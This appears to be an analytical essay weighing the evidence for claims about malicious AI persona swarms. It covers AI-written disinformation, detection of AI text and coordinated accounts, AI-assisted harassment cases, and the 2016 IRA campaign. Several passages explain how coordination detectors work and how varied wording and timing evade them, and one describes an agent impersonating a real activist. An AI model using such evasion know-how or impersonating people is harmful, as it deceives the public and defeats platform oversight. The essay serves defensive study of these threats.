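The *Science* paper says that AI can cheaply write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans, and cites two studies. In one, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues used 13 language models released between 2019 and 2024 to write news articles, account profiles, posts and replies for imaginary disinformation campaigns in the UK. In experiments, 2,340 participants judged whether a human or an AI had written each item. For nine of the models, they labelled the AI's text as human more than half the time. The rate was highest for Llama 3, at 62 per cent, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 59 per cent, and both rates were higher than the rate for text written by people.

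The evidence supports the paper's claim but is narrow. The two models beat human writers with false stories about members of parliament, but not with false information about local voting arrangements. Participants may also have assumed that about half the items were AI-written and balanced their guesses to match, since the more often they took AI text for human, the more often they took human text for AI (a correlation of −0.92). However, newer models generally did better in the study, and all 13 are now old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

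The other study, *Generative propaganda* by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), followed DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Linvill and Warren, who had sorted the IRA's trolls into types, co-wrote it. Until September 2023 the site copied articles from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, changing little except the name of the source. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site at the same time. The study didn't measure human-likeness, but it supports a different claim in the *Science* paper, that AI can expand propaganda without making it less credible.

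Software is better than people at recognising AI text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a trained classifier to separate real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from replies that nine open models wrote in the style of real users.

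When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then added examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts, and chose the most human-looking of 20 attempts, but the classifier was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Emotional tone and toxicity were among the remaining clues. The replies that best evaded detection were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also found clear differences in style, which prompting reduced only slightly.

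Eight of Pagan and colleagues' nine models were small, and the largest dated from 2024, so a current leading model might do better, although larger size didn't help within the study. The classifier also had an easier task than a platform would, because it was trained on output from the same models it was tested on, and half of the replies it was given were AI-written. As with bot detectors, its flags would be less reliable if AI replies were rarer. If 50 in every 1,000 replies were AI-written, a classifier that was right 75 per cent of the time about both AI and human replies would be wrong in roughly six of every seven flags.

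However, a long-lived persona gives a detector more than one post to judge. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 21 replies by the same account would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In practice the mistakes aren't independent, because someone who writes stiffly does so every day, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, investigators gain more evidence the longer a persona keeps posting.

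### Accounts that behave like people

The fox8 botnet of 2023 was detectable because its bots accidentally tweeted ChatGPT's refusals, which often included the phrase "as an AI language model". In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts. Most were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some of the suspicious ones kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Those links led the researchers to 1,140 accounts.

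The accounts were convincing individually. Most were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. They mixed original posts, replies and reposts. Botometer, the tool used for the 2016 bot estimates, classified almost none of them as bots, and Yang and Menczer say that even human experts couldn't easily tell that they were bots.

An OpenAI text detector did better in a controlled test, but it failed when Yang and Menczer applied it to ordinary Twitter users. It labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts as bots. They checked the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short posts caused many of the errors. The threshold for calling an account a bot was an average score of 52.7, and "Thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60.

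Individually, the fox8 accounts could pass as people, but they were much easier to spot as a group. They followed one another in unusually even numbers, about 13 each, whereas real follower counts vary widely. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group interested in AI. They also divided their activity among posts, replies and reposts in similar proportions, while real people's habits differed greatly.

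This is now a historical case. Operators can easily filter out refusals or use a model that doesn't refuse, as Yang and Menczer predicted. Their method also found only a careless operator, so it can't show how many careful ones there were. Nearly three years later, *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that detectors are still less accurate on LLM-run accounts, partly because most detectors rely on language or other isolated features of the content. It recommends analysing text and behaviour together.

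The more recent *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, from Two Six Technologies, compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits commercially if the threat seems serious and hard to detect. Its findings are still quite far from showing a flood of AI personas.

The accounts halved their posting volume over the period. Their number fluctuated between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns. Two Six Technologies concludes that operators weren't widely using AI agents to create accounts, because either they lacked the skills or X's defences were good enough to stop them. They seem to have used AI for pictures and translation instead. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts, which also went from a median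 of two languages to six.

The accounts' posting rhythm had also become more human. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. This fits the *Science* paper's prediction of irregular posting times but is in tension with its prediction of round-the-clock presence. Automated accounts need such quiet periods to pass as human, but a swarm could still be present all day by giving its personas different hours, much as the IRA did with its shifts.

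Better imitation hadn't brought most of the accounts an audience. A typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year with tens of thousands of followers. These averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, though some of those reactions came from other inauthentic accounts.

These findings are weaker evidence about swarms than they may seem. The company excluded "deep cover" accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, which is how a well-run swarm might behave. It also excluded accounts created to spread a single story. An operator who doesn't use agents to create accounts could still use them to run old ones. The data are good evidence that known types of campaign had not grown into huge swarms on X, but they can't rule out a small, well-hidden swarm.

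### How detectors find coordinated accounts

Schroeder and colleagues base their claim about older detectors on *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020; published in conference proceedings in 2021). Menczer co-wrote both papers. The 2020 paper's detection method is based on the assumption that real users are somewhat independent of one another, and it flags accounts that aren't, whether or not they are bots.

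1. The analyst decides what kind of coordination to look for and records the *traces* it would leave. These might be shared images, links or hashtags, the times of posts, or details of identity such as account names.
2. Software links each account to the traces it has left. Common traces can count for less, because it isn't suspicious for two people to share a picture that everyone is sharing.
3. The software compares the accounts and connects those with similar traces. The more similar two accounts are, the stronger the connection.
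4. The analyst discards the weak connections and looks for clusters among the accounts that remain. A person then inspects each cluster, since the method can't tell why its members are alike.

Timing gives the simplest example. Suppose two unconnected accounts each post 20 times a day, at random minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so any given post from one account has a 1 in 1,440 chance of falling in the same minute as any given post from the other. There are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to pair their posts, so the expected number of coincidences is:

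400 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.28 a day

That is about eight in a 30-day month. If the accounts coincide 60 times in a month, chance is a very poor explanation.

Real people don't post at random minutes, though. If both users post only during the same eight hours, their posts fall within 480 minutes, and the expected number rises to 0.83 a day, or 25 a month. Sixty coincidences would still be suspicious, but 30 wouldn't. Ten thousand accounts also form about 50 million pairs, so a match that occurs by chance in only one pair in a million would still turn up about 50 times. This is one reason to look for clusters of similar accounts and not just a single odd pair.

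To find groups promoting cryptocurrencies, Pacheco and colleagues divided time into half-hour intervals, excluded accounts with fewer than eight posts, and kept the 0.5 per cent of connections with the highest similarity. They didn't calculate the probability that these similarities arose by chance, and left formal tests to future work. Schroeder and colleagues describe the suspicious patterns as "statistically unlikely to be independent", which describes the idea fairly but makes the cited method sound more exact than it was.

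### What varied text and timing change

If every agent writes its own version of a message and posts it at its own time, two accounts in the same campaign may share no text and post at the same time no more often than unrelated accounts do. Comparing accounts for matching text and timing, which could expose earlier botnets, may therefore fail to link them.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much this matters by hiding AI-written campaigns among real Telegram messages. The scores below are the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

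| What the detector compares | Campaign that leaves a strong trace | Campaign that leaves a weak trace or none |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect, for copied messages | 0.36–0.53, for reworded messages |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97, for near-simultaneous posts | 0.42–0.54, for posts spread over hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93, for reworded messages with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80, for vague claims without such names |
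| Similar meaning | 1.00, for four campaign posts a day per channel | 0.87–0.94, for one vague post a day per channel |

The results for text and timing strongly support the *Science* paper's claim about older detectors, but the results for meaning are more mixed. Comparing the meaning of posts caught every campaign that posted often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For quiet campaigns, the scores overstate how useful the method is in practice. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one from the campaign, because some genuine channels resembled one another more closely than the campaign's channels did.

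Rewording also leaves other traces in place. After DC Weekly began rewriting its articles, searching for its sentences no longer led to the originals. Wack and colleagues could still match many stories to their sources because the facts, quotations and images were the same and the articles appeared on the same day. Pacheco and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that a campaign might paraphrase its messages with GPT-2, an early language model, so they looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, regardless of the rest of the text.

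Varied text and timing therefore defeat particular detectors, but not the general method of looking for improbable similarity. Schroeder and colleagues seem to agree, since they cite Pacheco and colleagues both for the detection that swarms can evade and for the monitoring they want platforms to adopt.

That monitoring would look for hidden clusters of accounts and for accounts whose narratives converge. In their essay, Marcus and colleagues propose looking for improbable correlations in accounts' "semantic trajectories", or how the subjects and opinions in their posts change over time. Suppose 200 accounts oppose a wind farm, all in different words and at different hours. If they all switch from complaining about noise to complaining about house prices within two days, and nothing in the news explains it, the shared change of subject links the accounts.

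*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* adds several possible signs of a swarm. Some accounts might always introduce claims while others always agree, or a group might move between platforms together or reassign its tasks after a platform intervenes. Olejnik and colleagues similarly recommend studying how roles, exposure and narratives develop across a whole campaign. But they warn that important signals may become clear only after the campaign has ended, and that outside researchers often can't get the data.

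Nobody has tested these proposals against a real swarm. They are plausible because a swarm's agents have to promote something in common. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, even agents that shared only a goal reposted more of the same content than ordinary users did.

### Real movements that look like swarms

Genuine campaigners also share a goal, and they have no reason to hide it. If a union asks its members to post about a strike at noon, hundreds of accounts may use the same hashtag and nearly the same words within minutes. A detector that looks for shared text and timing will find these accounts more easily than it finds a careful swarm.

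Pacheco and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for matching hashtag sequences during the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but they belonged to people who had signed up for an advocacy app, not to a botnet. Other harmless causes of similarity include the "share" buttons on news sites, which produce identical messages, and social movements that agree on a hashtag.

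Checking whether the accounts are bots doesn't solve the problem. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like bot scores and might have belonged to honest activists, paid trolls or well-disguised bots. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that coordinated patterns don't always come from manipulation, and that researchers need to separate deliberate coordination from behaviour that emerges when many people react to the same thing.

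In the Telegram tests, quiet campaigns were hard to catch without also flagging genuine channels. In the hardest case, ten campaign channels each posted one vague claim a day in a distinct voice. To catch eight of them, the detector that compared meaning also had to flag 16.6 per cent of the genuine channels, or as many as 32 of 195. At that upper figure, about four in five of the flagged channels would be genuine.

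These mistakes affected some groups of channels more than others. The detector flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29 per cent of channels that collect open-source intelligence, 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran had a very different bias. It flagged 62.5 per cent of the Israeli channels, but there were only eight of them, so the exact percentages mean little. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think both biases arise because some channels relay the same news agencies or repeat one another, which makes them look coordinated whatever their politics.

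*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* warns that detectors with little training data in an African language may flag innocent speakers and miss coordinated messages that use local or coded expressions. It recommends testing detectors separately for each language and dialect, with help from people who know it well.

Real and fake participation are also becoming harder to tell apart. In what researchers call "cyborg propaganda", real people use their own accounts to post messages that a central campaign has written with AI. They may believe what they post, but the apparent variety of opinion comes from one source. A detector could correctly identify the accounts as coordinated, but the platform would still have to decide whether to act against them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that, even without a campaign, ordinary posts may become more alike as more people write with AI, making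 coordinated groups harder to spot.

In their simulated version of Telegram, genuine channels sometimes restated a campaign's claims in their own words after seeing them, and detectors wrongly flagged some of these channels. In each run with one type of campaign, 11 of the roughly 65 genuine channels that the detector wrongly flagged had picked up the campaign's message. People persuaded by a swarm may therefore be among those most likely to be mistaken for part of it.

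Schroeder and colleagues say it is hard to tell malicious coordination from sudden bursts of real grassroots activity, and they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate those bursts. They also warn that people could discredit opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a process for correcting mistakes. But prompt disclosure could harm an innocent person if the public hears about the flag before anyone has reviewed it.

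## Harassment of real users

A harassment campaign would try to imitate sudden bursts of genuine anger. Schroeder and colleagues predict that thousands of personas could direct abuse at politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists, and at the people around them, adjusting it to each target's replies. The target might leave public life before anyone worked out that the anger was artificial.

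The paper offers no measurements of this harassment, and the passage cites no study. Human harassers have already done much of what the passage describes, so evidence is needed of what AI agents would add.

### Pile-ons, paid trolls, bots and swarms

In an organic pile-on, many real people attack someone at about the same time, usually because they have seen the same post. An operator runs the other kinds of attack.

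| Kind of attack | Who decides | What varies | What the target can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic pile-on | Each person, often after a well-known account criticises the target | Wording, tone, timing and motive | Accounts with real histories, some of which disagree with one another |
| Paid trolling campaign | Managers pick the target and themes, and staff write the messages | Wording, as far as staff time allows | Recurring accusations, often from busy accounts with few followers |
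| Scripted bot attack | An operator sets the rules in advance | Very little, perhaps a name or hashtag | Near-identical messages in bursts, and no sensible answer to a reply |
| Proposed swarm | An operator picks the target, and agents choose what to say and when | Wording, persona, timing and line of attack, depending on the target's replies | Strangers who each seem plausible and answer back |

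Replying to a scripted bot is a fairly good way to expose it, but replying wouldn't expose a swarm. To the target, a convincing swarm would look like a pile-on by real people, and only the platform would have the data to tell the two apart. Schroeder and colleagues say that swarms, unlike "conventional trolling", appear spontaneous, but paid trolls also try to appear spontaneous.

Real attacks often mix these kinds. In 2016 Ressa's news site, Rappler, traced a network of 26 fake Facebook accounts that it said was influencing nearly three million others. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, three "super trolls" were behind it. Bloggers who supported the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, then urged their followers to prove they weren't fake by flooding Ressa's page. A swarm could likewise start a pile-on that real people continue, and removing the agents would not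 stop it.

### The attacks on Maria Ressa

A well-documented harassment campaign targeted Ressa, who co-wrote the swarm paper, years before LLM agents could have run one. *Maria Ressa* (2021), by Julie Posetti, Diana Maynard and Kalina Bontcheva for the International Center for Journalists, covers 2016 to 2021. The researchers collected 399,131 tweets directed at her between December 2019 and February 2021, and about 57,000 Facebook posts and comments from the whole period. They used software to find and sort the abuse.

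Almost 60 per cent of the extracted attacks were meant to damage her credibility, typically by calling her a liar or the "queen of fake news". Over 40 per cent were personal, including sexist and racist abuse and threats of rape and murder. These percentages seem to describe fewer than 3,000 highly explicit posts rather than the whole collection. On her professional Facebook page, 54 per cent of 9,433 comments attacked her and 4 per cent supported her. At one point she recorded more than 90 hate messages an hour.

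These figures probably understate the abuse. The researchers estimate that their software catches only about half of abusive messages in English, and it handled images badly. They also had no access to Ressa's private messages, where she says the worst abuse arrived.

Some of the attacks looked organised. The analytics firm Graphika examined 196,000 tweets from the nine days around Ressa's conviction for "cyberlibel" in June 2020. The largest group of tweets supported her, but more than 40 pro-Duterte accounts each mentioned her over 30 times. Many of the pro-Duterte accounts were new and had hardly any followers. This is good reason to suspect coordination but doesn't prove it, since a verdict in the news also attracts new and angry users. In one count, 1,218 highly abusive tweets came from 878 accounts, and the busiest account sent only 13. Either a well-run swarm or an ordinary crowd could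 produce that pattern.

ICFJ concludes that the abuse helped create the conditions for Ressa's prosecution. A pro-Duterte blogger launched the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa in May 2017, and the authorities arrested her in February 2019. This sequence is consistent with ICFJ's conclusion, but such a hostile government might have prosecuted her even without the abuse. Rappler was a partner in the research and supplied much of the Facebook data, so the study was not fully independent of its subject.

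Maria Ressa kept running Rappler and investigating the people behind the harassment campaign against her. She told GIJN, "I just refuse to let intimidation win." But she stopped posting on her professional Facebook page in 2019. Stricter moderation had not reduced the attacks there, which dropped only when she began to post less.

### AI-assisted harassment in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most detailed recent case. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was writing status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese state. According to the reports, 300 people in one province worked on these operations, and similar teams existed elsewhere. Together, the reports listed more than 100 tactics and thousands of fake accounts.

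Several of the operations were harassment. Staff claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and a 2023 Voice of America report confirms that such material circulated. They said they had used over 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan account on X to post hostile comments, send terrorist images privately and file false complaints. The human operators also described adapting to a target's responses. They said they posted abuse at another critic, Hui Bo, until he argued back, and then reported his replies to X thousands of times.

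The user mostly had ChatGPT edit and polish the reports. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without its help. The user said that teams also used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, largely with models they ran themselves. Some false complaints, the user said, included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of these claims. It describes hundreds of human operators and no AI agent that chose a target or ran an attack alone.

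In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described another group, probably staff at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The group asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and his team. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The group also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This is closer to a swarm than editing reports is, but people still chose the targets and requested the text. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no reaction.

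Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, reports a similar division of labour. A user aligned with the Chinese government planned mass reporting and bot amplification against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. Anthropic describes the reporting and amplification as planned, not as carried out. Claude declined to create fake personas on a large scale.

Another case in the same report came closer to an agent acting alone, but its purpose was political persuasion and recruitment, not abuse. People linked to an Iranian opposition group gave a shared agent long-term memory files and had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The agent then posed as the activist in tailored conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realise they were talking to AI. The memory files let it keep producing content without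 a person directing each session, although a committee reviewed the group's work. Someone could use the same ability to abuse people, but none of these reports describes an agent doing so.

Survey evidence is broader but much vaguer. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed women in 119 countries who worked in journalism, human rights or public communication. Of the 558 who answered a question about AI, 24 per cent said they had experienced online abuse involving it. The question covered any use of AI, including fake sexual images, so the figure doesn't measure swarms. Respondents could also report only what they had noticed, and the recipient of a well-written insult can't easily tell whether AI wrote it. The researchers recruited through professional networks and say the results can't be generalised. Posetti now works at a forensics lab that Ressa founded.

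### Why harassment needs less than persuasion

A campaign to intimidate a councillor has to reach only one person, who is already reading the replies, while a campaign to influence an election has to reach a great many people and change what some of them think or do. If 50 accounts each send the councillor four hostile messages a day, the councillor gets 200 messages, or about one every five minutes of a 16-hour day. If the same accounts instead posted 200 messages aimed at the public, and each got 200 views, the total would be 40,000 views, or one for every 250 voters in a country with ten million voters.

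Evidence that the IRA had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout therefore doesn't show that harassment would fail. Low engagement doesn't show this either, because a threat can frighten its recipient without getting any likes. In one update, the Chinese operator counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. Yet the operator also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped entirely. OpenAI argues in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that judging these operations by likes and retweets misses the point. That seems right, but an operator writing to superiors has good reason to exaggerate success. Hui Bo, Teacher Li and the pro-Taiwan account were all still active at the end of November 2025.

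Harassment that aims to discredit someone needs an audience. Calling Ressa a liar does more harm if her readers, sources or colleagues believe it, so weak persuasion would limit that damage. But a false accusation might need to convince only an employer or a landlord, and the Chinese operator described making accusations to both.

The evidence that abuse makes people say less is stronger than the evidence that it drives them out. In *Tipping point*, a second report on the same survey, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that 41 per cent of the women censored themselves on social media because of online abuse, and 19 per cent did so at work. Nearly a quarter reported being diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to the abuse. Among women journalists, self-censorship on social media rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 45 per cent. The difference is statistically significant,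 but the two surveys questioned different groups of volunteers, so some of it may reflect who chose to answer.

Leaving altogether was much rarer. According to The Journalist's Resource, 11 per cent of women in the earlier survey had missed work to recover from online attacks and 2 per cent had quit journalism. The second figure is probably too low, because a survey of journalists will miss many who have left. Even so, targets seem more likely to go silent on particular subjects than to withdraw from public life, the extreme outcome the swarm paper describes.

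None of this shows that AI makes the harm worse. Ressa was receiving 90 hate messages an hour without it, and the difference between 90 and 900 may matter little to someone who can't read them all. Cheaper abuse could matter more to people nobody would have paid a troll farm to attack, such as a witness in a local corruption case. It is also unclear how much more an insult hurts when an agent has tailored it to the target. Testing this by abusing volunteers would be unethical, and simulated users can't replace them as they can in studies of how posts spread.

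### Blocking, filtering and removal

Blocking works well against a few persistent accounts but badly against thousands, because the target usually has to see a message before blocking its sender. At ten seconds each, blocking 5,000 personas would take almost 14 hours. Accepting replies and messages only from known accounts is much more effective, since it keeps out any number of strangers. But a journalist who does that also loses tips from strangers, and the personas can still post about the journalist elsewhere or write to colleagues.

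Filters that look for offensive words can miss threats that don't use any. In February 2021, Ressa received a death threat on Twitter whose message contained no abusive terms and whose meaning depended on text in an image. It was still visible two weeks after Posetti reported it. An LLM could write any number of threats without obvious keywords, although a filter that used an LLM might detect many of them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that if platforms pooled users' feedback from the proposed "AI shields", which would hide suspect posts, swarms could use false reports to blacklist their opponents.

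According to the Chinese operator, platforms took down almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi. Ressa's attackers lasted longer. Of the 878 accounts behind the highly abusive tweets, 51 (about 6 per cent) were under suspension in February 2021, compared with about 3 per cent of all the accounts in the Twitter data. Another 109 had been deleted, by their owners or by Twitter. Ressa found Twitter's reporting tool more useful than Facebook's, partly because it grouped similar tweets together, but grouping would help less if every persona wrote something different.

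Faster, more automatic removal would also give harassers another way to attack real users. The Chinese operator claimed that the flood of complaints about Hui Bo had led X to restrict his account. OpenAI confirmed the restriction but not its cause. It also found several accounts that used his name and picture and appeared above his real account in search results. A platform that responds to the number of complaints would be especially vulnerable to a swarm, because each persona could complain about the same innocent post in different words.

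## Whether AI removes what limited the 2016 operation

A campaign to swing an election has to get the attention of millions of people, unlike one to harass a single person. Schroeder and colleagues use the IRA to show how hard that was for an operation run by people, and suggest that AI makes it easier. They discuss this briefly, and the full argument depends on four premises.

1. The IRA's Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or votes.
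2. The cost of labour, the pace of posting and slow revision held it back.
3. AI agents remove those limits.
4. No other limit would hold a swarm back.

The *Science* paper concludes that swarms could succeed where the IRA did not. It reports the IRA's lack of effect as a finding, but is more cautious in its claims about labour and AI. Its argument also depends on an unstated assumption that no other limit would hold a swarm back, because removing one obstacle doesn't help much if a bigger one remains.

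### What the study of the IRA's tweets measured

The finding comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which linked a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. The polling company YouGov interviewed them three times between April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by accounts these people followed, and identified those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign states.

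They counted an exposure whenever an account someone followed wrote or reposted one of these posts. They couldn't tell whether the person saw the post.

The study found 786,634 exposures to foreign campaigns, 86 per cent of them to Russian posts. The most exposed 1 per cent of respondents had 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian posts, and the most exposed 10 per cent had 98 per cent.

| Respondents | Share of Russian exposures | Russian posts per person over eight months |
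|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% (15 people) | 70% | About 31,600, or 140 a day |
| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | About 1,400, or 6 a day |
| Remaining 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | About 10 |

Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed differently from everyone else. They looked at political ideology and eight issues, such as the proposed wall on the Mexican border, and at how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton were on each. They also used three measures of voting preference. None of these showed a meaningful relationship with exposure. Their best estimate was that the Russian posts lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

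That interval makes it very unlikely that the tweets decided the election. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, even a 0.78-point gain for Trump among users would be about 0.16 points across the electorate. That would widen his margin by about 0.33 points if every extra vote came from Clinton. Trump won Michigan by less than that, but Clinton also needed Wisconsin, which he won by 0.77 points.

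The evidence on opinions is less conclusive. For 17 of the 18 opinion measures, the study ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If people's answers on a 100-point scale typically changed by 25 points between interviews, 0.2 standard deviations would be 5 points. Large field experiments cited in the study found that targeted ads about political issues moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The study therefore couldn't exclude an effect that an ordinary campaign would consider a success.

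It is also weak evidence of how heavy exposure affects an ordinary voter. About 63 per cent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, but outside the most exposed tenth, these people averaged only about 17 in eight months. So few tweets would be unlikely to change many votes. The heavily exposed respondents were few and mostly strong Republicans. Exposure wasn't random, and Eady and colleagues say they can't be confident that the relationships they estimated are causal. They also studied only Twitter, and the IRA had far more engagement on Instagram.

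The *Science* paper summarises the study slightly inaccurately. Schroeder and colleagues write that 1 per cent of users "saw 70% of its content", but the study found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of *exposures*. If one post reaches a thousand feeds and 999 others reach one feed each, the first post produces about half the exposures but is only a thousandth of the content. The paper also says there was no detectable effect on turnout, which goes beyond the evidence because the study's main analysis doesn't test turnout separately. It counts staying at home as one of several ways to abandon a preferred candidate, along with voting for the opponent or a third party. Neither inaccuracy overturns the study's finding on votes.

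### Whether labour and speed held the IRA back

Schroeder and colleagues explained the IRA's lack of effect in their May 2025 preprint: "Human labor, blunt messaging, and slow iteration capped its reach." They added that LLMs "remove those caps". They are more careful in the published paper, where they omit blunt messaging and say only that the IRA example "highlights" limits of cost, cadence and iteration that AI "can help overcome". They acknowledge that technical limits don't entirely explain the IRA's failure, since it also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust.

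The change makes the paper more accurate, because the study by Eady and colleagues didn't test whether labour or speed had limited the 2016 operation. But it also weakens the argument. If the IRA was partly trying to create distrust, a null result on votes doesn't show that it failed, and it is less clear what AI would need to fix. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. That effect would have depended on investigators and journalists discovering the operation, and more staff or faster posting wouldn't necessarily have made this more likely.

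A rival explanation is that the tweets mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most of them were going to vote for Trump anyway, so even a perfectly persuasive post could have won few votes.

Posting more wouldn't have solved this. If the IRA had written ten times as much and the posts had spread along the same routes, the 15 most exposed respondents would have had 1,400 Russian posts a day, while the least exposed 90 per cent would still have had only one every two or three days. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians, compared with about four from Russian accounts.

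The IRA does not seem to have been short of accounts either. One per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the exposures. That is roughly 38 accounts, if the list was about as long as the Senate committee's count of 3,800. Even if AI gave every persona the care that only the best 38 received, the personas would compete with one another and with real people for followers, so there might be more successes, but not 3,800.

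The two explanations overlap. An operation that learned faster might have noticed that it was reaching people who already agreed with it and looked for undecided voters instead. Swarms that map communities are supposed to do this. But IRA managers already monitored their audiences closely, and they may have wanted to reach strong Republicans, to keep them angry or get them to the polls.

Large election campaigns are a better test of whether money and labour limit persuasion, because they have plenty of both. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) puts spending on the 2024 US elections at more than $15 billion. At $1.25 million a month, the IRA's entire parent project would have needed a thousand years to spend that much. Yet political advertising had small effects in the experiments the paper reviews. In one, Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of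 754 advertisements each over eight months, more than 40 times the 17 posts that most exposed Twitter users had from the Russians. The advertisements had minimal impact, with small but real effects on turnout.

This is strong evidence that producing more would not have been enough for the IRA. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because people know that an advertisement comes from a campaign and discount it. They might be more receptive to a persona that has swapped recipes with them for six months.

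### Cheap content and scarce attention

Few people dispute that AI relaxes the limits on production. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a July test that uses material from real state-backed operations, notes that such operations used to need large budgets and staffs, and that models can now write suitable posts in dozens of languages at very little extra cost. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, accept this too, but expect it to matter most for "lower-capacity actors". The Russian state could already afford a troll farm, but a small party or a local business might not have been able to, so cheap AI labour may mainly benefit operators quite unlike the IRA.

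The same researchers expect durable changes in public opinion to remain difficult at scale. DiResta, one of the researchers who studied the IRA for the Senate, accepts in an October 2026 article, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

The main objection to the swarm argument is that content was never the limiting factor. After the 2024 US election, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argued that generative AI reduces the cost of creating misinformation but not the cost of distributing it. Simon and Altay develop this argument and identify attention as "the main bottleneck". A false story has no effect until somebody sees it. Voters already have more messages than they can read during an election,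 so an extra million posts mostly compete with one another and with everything else in the feed.

They add that demand matters more than supply. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out, and the internet already has more than enough for them. Extra supply would change little unless some demand had gone unmet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly cites some theoretical work and simulations suggesting that distribution costs and the difficulty of persuasion limit AI's impact.

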